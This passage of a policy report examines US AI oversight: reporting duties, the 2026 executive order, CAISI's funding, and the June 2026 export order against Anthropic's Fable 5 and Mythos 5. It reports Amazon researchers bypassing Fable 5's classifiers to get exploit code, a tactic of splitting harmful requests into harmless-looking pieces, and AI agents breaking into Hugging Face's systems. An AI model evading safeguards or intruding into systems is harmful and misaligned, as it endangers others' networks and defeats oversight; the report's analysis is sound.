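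The closest partnership is with the United Kingdom. The two institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 and jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. A wider technology agreement in September 2025 promised further work between them but was not legally binding, and the Trump administration suspended it three months later over unrelated trade disputes. An agreement under section 123 would have been harder to suspend, but the looser form let the institutes start work within months.

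This cooperation rests on general laws. NIST has long had authority to work on measurement and standards, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs the executive branch to support cooperation with allies on AI research and assessment. Congress set no conditions for sharing test results or dangerous findings, and reserved no time for its own review. But since 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of significant non-binding arrangements as well as binding agreements. Committee leaders can also request the text of non-binding arrangements that the department does not consider significant.

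The United States and China have a nuclear cooperation agreement that runs until 2045, but their AI diplomacy has produced much less. Officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no inspections and no vote in Congress. A month later, Congress wrote a related American policy into the defense act, stating that AI should not undermine the requirement for human action in carrying out a President's nuclear orders. The policy does not bind China, but it could outlast the two countries' diplomacy on AI.

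In September 2024 the United States also signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but signing alone does not make the country a party.

### What the AI bills would add

Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes the most developed proposal in Congress for international AI cooperation, which is one section of a much larger draft. The Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST would jointly lead American work on international AI standards. They would form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote standards led by private companies, support joint research and share cybersecurity practices. Member countries would need advanced science and technology, and would have to follow standards principles compatible with World Trade Organization rules. The same draft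 would give CAISI a basis in statute. A 2024 Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, also called for coalitions on AI standards, but it never became law.

The draft excludes China from its coalitions unless the US Trade Representative certifies that China complies with WTO rules. This is an odd test for AI cooperation, because China's farm subsidies or treatment of foreign investors could keep it out of a cybersecurity coalition, but a country with good trade practices could join despite careless laboratories. A President could still negotiate with Beijing about AI risks outside the coalitions.

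The draft's section 411 differs from section 123 in a more basic way. It directs officials to cooperate with specified partners, but the summary mentions no required promises from those partners about stolen weights, resale or military use, and no review by Congress. This is reasonable for technical standards, which are mostly public, but would be too little for an agreement to share the weights of a powerful model or secret test results about biological weapons.

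### Chips, weights and plutonium

Several proposals borrow from nuclear policy. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI might eventually need an international body like the IAEA. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024, under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of safe AI and keep other countries from undercutting them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the Atomic Energy Act's rules for classifying nuclear research as a precedent for keeping dangerous AI research secret.

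They expect First Amendment problems. An order forbidding scientists to publish is presumptively unconstitutional, and to justify one the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. An AI version of section 123 that controlled transfers of chips and weights would therefore face less legal risk than one that restricted what researchers may tell foreign colleagues.

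The practical objection is harder to answer, because nuclear safeguards depend on counting material. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material they can weigh, and treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can't track copies of an AI model by weight, and copying a model leaves the original in place. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which would fit on a one-terabyte drive at one byte each.

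| Nuclear condition | Applied to AI chips | Applied to model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account for what was supplied | Possible with serial numbers and location checks | Copies leave nothing missing |
| Return it on demand | Possible, if the chips can be found | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| No transfer to others without consent | Missing chips are evidence of a breach | A thief or insider can send a copy unnoticed |
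| No further processing without consent | Inspectors could check large training runs | Retraining a model can take little computing |
| No military use | Hard to see from outside a data centre | Hard to see anywhere |

Chips are a better analogue to plutonium than model weights are, but an imperfect one. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, while developers keep getting more from each chip. Smugglers have also already copied chips' serial numbers to fool American inspectors.

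Nuclear verification has also been less reliable than the objection assumes. Inspectors counting Iraq's declared material missed its secret programme, and a country can hide centrifuges in a small building. The IAEA responded with broader access, environmental sampling and short-notice visits. An AI agreement could use similar methods, such as interviews with engineers, access to training records and checks on electricity use. Inspectors would still struggle to find a stolen model running on a modest number of chips.

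Congress could copy the form of section 123, even though model weights cannot be counted the way nuclear material can. It could require a partner to guard weights against theft, report a breach within days, seek consent before passing anything on, and let American inspectors into data centres with large numbers of American chips. These duties would remain useful as models improved. An agency would have to decide which models the duties cover and how many chips make a data centre subject to inspection, and revise those decisions more often than nuclear officials have had to.

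A partner might not need the weights. American companies already let foreign customers use models that stay on the companies' computers, and they can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Reports about the Saudi deal describe a similar arrangement for enrichment, in which Americans would run a "black box" plant on Saudi soil without revealing how the centrifuges work. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could leak and that the host could seize the plant in a crisis. A data centre abroad carries the same risks if the weights are inside it. Keeping the weights in the United States avoids those risks, but a foreign government may not want to run its hospitals or army on a service that Washington can switch off.

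## Monitoring AI threats: reporting duties, government testing and staff

Congress has never required AI developers to tell the federal government which models they are training, what those models can do or when something goes wrong. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both tried to get this information by executive order, Biden by requiring developers to report it and Trump by inviting them to cooperate. American negotiators would find it awkward to ask foreign partners to report a stolen AI model within days when Congress has set no such duty at home.

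### What monitoring involves

A government that wants to monitor AI first has to learn which models exist. Congress can write most of a reporting duty into a statute, including how much training computation triggers it. Officials still have to decide the hard cases, such as whether ten fine-tuned versions of a model count as one model or ten. Some capable models will also fall below any threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, a common threshold in AI laws and bills.

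A statute can give officials a right of access to AI models for testing, set the length of the test period and name the dangers to look for, but it can't settle how hard the testers should try. A model that refuses to write an attack program may write it if the request is split into small, harmless-looking pieces. A low score for dangerous behavior can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the testers gave up early. Telling the two apart takes experience with earlier models, and developers keep changing their safeguards.

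Incident reports cover what the tests missed. Congress can set the deadline for reporting, who receives the reports and how trade secrets are protected. Defining an incident is harder. The break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 clearly was one. It is less clear whether a model that tries a stolen password during a test and fails has caused an incident, and if developers had to report every such event, officials would struggle to find the reports that matter.

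Finally, analysts compare this information with intelligence. A report that someone copied a model's weights becomes more urgent if the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has seen a foreign military unit trying to run the same model. Congress can say which agencies must share information and how often they must brief its committees, but it cannot list in advance which facts will be connected.

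### The 2023 reporting duty

To monitor AI threats, President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied mainly on reporting duties. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its own safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

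Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of that year, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order's general threshold was roughly five times higher, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The order also let Commerce replace the numbers, but they applied until the department did so, which gave companies a definition from the start.

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from businesses when he needs it to carry out the act. The Commerce Department had long used that power to survey industries that supply the military. The administration reasoned that the government also needed to know whether American companies could supply safe and reliable AI for defense.

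The 20 state attorneys general whom Thierer cited in his testimony to Congress rejected that reasoning. They wrote that the order "is about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Their objection has some force, because the act clearly covers a survey of what an industry can produce, but a standing duty to hand over safety test results looks more like supervision. However, the act gives broad power to collect information, and the duty did not restrict anyone's research. No court decided whether the act authorized the duty.

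Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024. That September, BIS proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any covered training they planned for the next six months. It took comments until October but did not finish the rule before the administration changed. Thierer had pointed out in 2024 that a different president could change an order like Biden's "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

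The order also covered cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring them to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule might have revealed training that no developer would report voluntarily, but Commerce did not finish it either.

### Executive Order 14409

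On June 2, 2026, sixteen months after the revocation, Trump signed his own order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. An earlier, unsigned draft would have asked developers to submit models for review 90 days ahead, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The final order cut this to 30 days.

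*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified benchmarking process that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses this process to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the President's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks.

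The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can repair their defenses.

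The order also says that nothing in this section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence limits how officials may read the order, but it does not remove their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to order restrictions on two Anthropic models.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
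|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| How a developer finds out | By estimating its own computation | By asking the government |
| What a developer must do | Report its plans, security and test results | Nothing; it may offer access |
| Main agency | Commerce Department | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
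| Statute named for the developer provisions | Defense Production Act | None |

The 2026 test is a better measure of danger than a compute threshold because it is based on what a model can do. But officials can't fully apply it until there is a model to test, while a compute threshold gives them warning before training begins. The test also covers only cyberattacks, so the order would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen.

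With the duty gone, the government no longer needs a statute to support it, but the scheme could leave gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways it could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. A future president could also revoke this order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

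### The framework nobody published

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it said. The administration did not plan to release the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

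In late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had opposed the H200 sales, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies were involved. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories also had a commercial worry,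 with critics warning that the government might be deciding who gets a head start.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the benchmarks could reveal to adversaries which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but it does not apply to the administrative terms. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which should contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners. Publishing the framework would show a bank or hospital system how to apply for early access to a model without revealing anything about hacking.

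Secrecy also removes the usual checks on an agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria for covered models will not go through public notice and comment, and a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. GAO can still demand agency records, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Congress could, without helping attackers, require a public report each year on how many models the NSA tested, how long the tests took and how many releases the government asked developers to delay.

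### Voluntary in name

The Center for American Progress argues that the scheme already works as a license. On June 26, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider release. The law did not require OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen how the export order affected a competitor.

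This seems to describe the pressure on developers accurately, though one release is a small sample and OpenAI had its own reasons to want cautious partners to try the model first. A company refused a license under an ordinary statute gets a written reason and can usually appeal, but a company that agrees to a request gets neither, and the 2026 order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. The think tank wants Congress to give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

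Ropes & Gray expects the same change to happen more slowly. When most large developers join a voluntary programme, insurers, customers and courts may come to treat participation as the standard of care, and a company that stays out then has to explain why. Foreign developers face another difficulty, because their own governments may object if they give a model to an American intelligence agency.

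### The cyber incident law of 2022

Congress has created a federal duty to report computer attacks, though it did not design that duty for AI. In March 2022, after attacks on a fuel pipeline and a large meat producer, it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. The law applies to companies and other bodies in 16 sectors, including energy, banking and health care.

| Subject | What Congress fixed | What it left to CISA |
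|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for reports | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The date on which the duties begin |
| Who reports | Entities in critical infrastructure sectors, with factors for choosing among them | Which entities are covered |
| What they report | Minimum kinds of harm, such as serious disruption of operations | The full definition of a covered incident |
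| Contents | The main items | The exact questions and form |
| Enforcement | A request for information, then a subpoena, then a lawsuit by the Justice Department | When to use each step |
| The rule itself | A proposal within 24 months and a final rule 18 months after that | How to meet the deadlines |

The division of work looks sensible because CISA knows more than Congress about which small water utilities attackers could use to cause wide damage. To make companies less reluctant to report, Congress generally barred regulators from punishing a company based on information they got only from its report, and it exempted the reports from public records requests.

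More than four and a half years later, nobody has to report anything under the act. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, about three weeks late. It estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 entities, according to Paubox's *Industry groups push CISA to narrow cyber incident reporting rule* (2026). Companies objected to that number. They also warned that the broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with minor reports, that the rule overlapped with other reporting duties, and that it would collect sensitive information from victims, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

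CISA missed the statutory deadline for the final rule in October 2025 and then its own new target of May 2026. It planned more meetings with industry for the spring, but a lapse in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed them until June (Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). CISA sent the final text to the White House for review on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still there on November 10. In the meantime, CISA had added questions about attackers' techniques to the form companies use to report incidents.

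Politics and staffing caused some of the delay, but the way Congress wrote the act made the delay matter more. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* explains that the duties apply only once the final rule takes effect. Congress could have named a first group, such as the largest power companies and hospitals, and bound them to a rough definition of an incident until CISA wrote a better one. Biden's order did this with its temporary threshold of 10^26 operations. An AI reporting law could do the same, so that a slow agency would delay improvements to the definition but not the duty to report. The first definition would sometimes be wrong, but developers would still report while officials corrected it.

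The 2022 act would also fit many AI incidents poorly because it requires the victim to report. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had records of what its agents did and why. Anthropic then disclosed three similar cases involving its own models, and Meta became the third large developer to report one, according to Nolan. All three companies disclosed voluntarily. A federal duty modelled on the 2022 act would have to cover the developer of the system that caused the harm, as some state laws now do for serious AI incidents.

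### CISA's missing staff

CISA needs staff to read the incident reports it receives. If one in a hundred of the 300,000 covered entities had a reportable incident in a year, CISA would receive 3,000 reports, about eight a day, and would have to work out which ones came from the same attack. According to MeriTalk's article on the fiscal 2027 budget request, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration wanted to cut its budget by another $707 million. The White House budget office accused the agency of having focused more on censorship than on protecting critical systems.

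By September 2026, CISA was preparing to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while it finished the rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The new staff will help, but they will arrive after it has written much of the rule they will administer.

The June AI order gave CISA more work. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share the software flaws that AI finds and agree on which to repair first. The Congressional Research Service found that the order provides no money for this and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for fiscal 2027. If the clearinghouse receives thousands of flaws from AI models and has only a handful of engineers to check them, the companies with the best in-house engineers will probably benefit most.

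### CAISI's budget and its directors

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has done most of the government's public work on frontier models. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026). The earlier agreements gave CAISI access to major models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results.

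CAISI is very small for this task. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its 2026 funding at $11.0 million, about 1.3 percent of the $843.9 million for NIST's laboratories as a whole. The fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million but cut the laboratories' total to $729.2 million. CAISI's larger budget would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks, studies of Chinese models and assessments of general AI progress.

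At a rough estimate, an experienced specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, so $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. Congress has been cautious too. For fiscal 2026 it directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, with no more than $10 million of that for expanding the work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

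Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in 2026, but appointed Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, in late April (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Fall was the third head of the testing body to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News (*Third AI leader out in a year*). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had joined in 2024, also left in 2026.

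Shortly after Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses decide what to avoid. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

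Budd's arrangement has a practical advantage. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks and can use secret evidence, while a civilian laboratory can discuss its methods with university researchers and foreign partners. But CAISI has no statute of its own to protect its right to publish. Congress could require it to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, and let officials withhold details that would help an attacker. Officials would still decide which details to withhold, but they could no longer withhold everything.

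### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has more staff and money than CAISI. The British government started it in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The institute has since said it has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Those figures are consistent with Winter and Bullock's comparison, which gave it roughly ten times CAISI's funding. If Congress approved the full $28 million for CAISI, the ratio would fall to about three to one.

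British ministers set up the institute inside a government department, without an act of Parliament giving it powers over developers, so it cannot demand a model, stop a release or fine a company. Developers have still let it test leading models before release, partly because its specialists find weaknesses that the companies' own testers have missed, and partly because refusing a friendly government would look bad.

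The arrangement works best when a developer has little to hide. A company in a hurry could hand over a model two days before release, or an early version without the tools that make it dangerous, and the institute could only complain. A short statute requiring timely access to the finished model would fix this without giving anyone the power to block a release. The same statute would help CAISI less at first, because with $11 million it could not thoroughly test every model the law entitled it to see.

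## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government helped Anthropic test the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 before it was released on June 9, 2026. No law required Anthropic to wait for their approval. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export control law to demand that Anthropic get a license before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

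### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

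Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic may have had only 90 minutes to consider the request, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

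Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, the company needed a license to supply either model to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. The Wall Street Journal reported that he answered "That's the point" when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him the company could no longer keep the model available.

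The shutdown also cut off the people using Mythos 5 to repair software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies asked the government to lift the ban. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, although its institute had helped test the safeguards.

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. He let a list of approved organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The State of AI cites a Reuters count of more than 100 approved companies and institutions. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew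 all the controls. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, as Bove (2026) reported.

### Two explanations and an unpublished test

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his first letter. Officials later gave reasons, mostly anonymously. The official who spoke to Axios said that another company had bypassed the safeguards and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic could address the first reason by repairing its safeguards, but it could not strengthen the government's defenses.

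David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. He said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor. It repeated Amazon's work with less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report, agreed that the report should never have led to an export control.

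This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. A cautious official would also want to know whether the same method could get more harmful output from Fable 5. Thezvi proposes trying the method on real software containing flaws that Mythos can exploit but weaker models cannot, then comparing the results. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the obvious body to run this test.

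CAISI examined the safeguards, but the public has only Anthropic's description of the result. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the case for an emergency order looks weaker, although even very strong safeguards might be inadequate for a model this good at hacking.

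On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access. A month later, after both models had returned, Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that no one yet knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The government had not explained publicly how Amazon's finding met a legal standard. It had also settled the terms of release in private, and Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and cooperate with officials.

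### What an "is informed" letter does

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS, the department's export control agency, tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft or public comments, and BIS does not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They often come before a public rule and usually concern particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign customer.

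According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is section 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 export control law. Under the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Secretary of Commerce must control exports of certain emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Congress anticipated letters like this one by allowing him to use "interim controls", such as informing a company that it needs a license.

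But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process described in the same section. Several departments must consider what other countries are developing, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would work. The public must also have a chance to comment. Lutnick acted three days after the models' release, so there was no time to complete this process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department could argue that an earlier process had already identified a broader class of AI technology. The four House members asked how the department had met the requirement.

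The other ground is BIS's regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the agency require a license when an export carries an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military intelligence in China, Russia and a few other countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a license if it applied.

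The government's best argument for applying the order to a French bank that uses Fable 5 to check its software is the risk of diversion. Someone at the bank could share a password with a Russian spy agency or pass on the model's answers. Lutnick's later letters did refer to diversion risks. But almost anything on the internet can be passed on this way, so if that possibility were enough, the regulation's list of countries would hardly limit BIS.

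### When using a model counts as an export

Export controls can apply to information shared within the United States. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule covers the "release" of technology or source code to anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups.

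Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, found the government's authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. He distinguished three things the government might be controlling, and its case is much stronger for some than for others.

| What the government might control | Foreigners affected | Main legal difficulty |
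|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who work with them directly | Commerce abandoned a Biden-era rule that had put weights on its control list |
| Dangerous answers | Users who get past the safeguards | Commerce must name the controlled goods or software that the answers help someone make or use |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

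Lutnick's letter turned out to cover the models as a whole, so the government needs the broadest of these theories to justify cutting off ordinary customers. Mayer Brown points to BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the agency's website, which treat remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over some foreign remote access. The vote suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

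Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest argument against the order. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

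The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison is useful mainly for cases involving foreigners inside the United States, because sending a finished program abroad can still be an export.

The essay understates one objection to the order by treating export control law as having no protection for trade in "informational materials", such as publications. The 1977 emergency law has one, and section 4817, which Lutnick cited, bars the Secretary from using that section to control technology covered by the emergency law's exceptions. A court would still have to decide whether a model's answers are informational materials, and it might hesitate to protect working attack code.

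In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a cautious official stops a dangerous export first and argues about the technical merits later. This is a good reason to act quickly if foreign use of a model is an export, but it does not show that such use is an export. The order's legal support was strongest for keeping foreign employees away from the weights and much weaker for cutting off customers, who were nearly everyone affected.

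### The major questions doctrine and the missing plaintiff

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast importance. The order has several features that make courts suspicious: Commerce had never used export controls to stop people from using an AI model, Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the House had recently voted to give BIS a power on which the order already relied.

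The government would reply that Congress wrote the 2018 law for new technologies and expressly provided for interim controls, and that export controls belong to foreign affairs, where the tariff case of February 2026 left the doctrine's reach unsettled. The foreign affairs argument is somewhat weaker when an order governs what a resident of Ohio on a work visa may do with a computer program, and in practice what American citizens may do as well. A court could also avoid the doctrine by deciding that "export" and "release", in their ordinary sense, do not cover answering a customer's question.

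Anthropic did not sue over the order, but Legion LegalTech, a small American customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the export statute. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Because Congress shielded export controls from ordinary judicial review, Legion has to show that Lutnick exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which lets the government argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

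Anthropic had a stronger interest in suing but more to lose. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label it a supply chain risk. Thezvi thought that the company would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that a lawsuit would ruin the chance of a quick settlement. Intel and Nvidia had also settled with the government instead of suing.

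### One department, then a warning to the others

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS can create a new license requirement by letter without their formal approval. An application to export one machine may therefore get more interagency review than an order restricting a model worldwide.

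Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and when members pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to every company.

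Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the President's June order, which was supposed to be voluntary.

OpenAI had already limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. OpenAI received no order, so its customers had even less to challenge in court than Anthropic's did.

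### Licensing without a licensing law

The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". He dislikes formal licensing and compares it with the Food and Drug Administration's power over new medicines, which he considers slow and open to political abuse. Yet he thinks the current approach may be worse, because a regulator created by Congress would at least have to publish technical reasons and hear appeals. He wants Congress to define the significant risks that justify intervention and to limit what officials may do about them.

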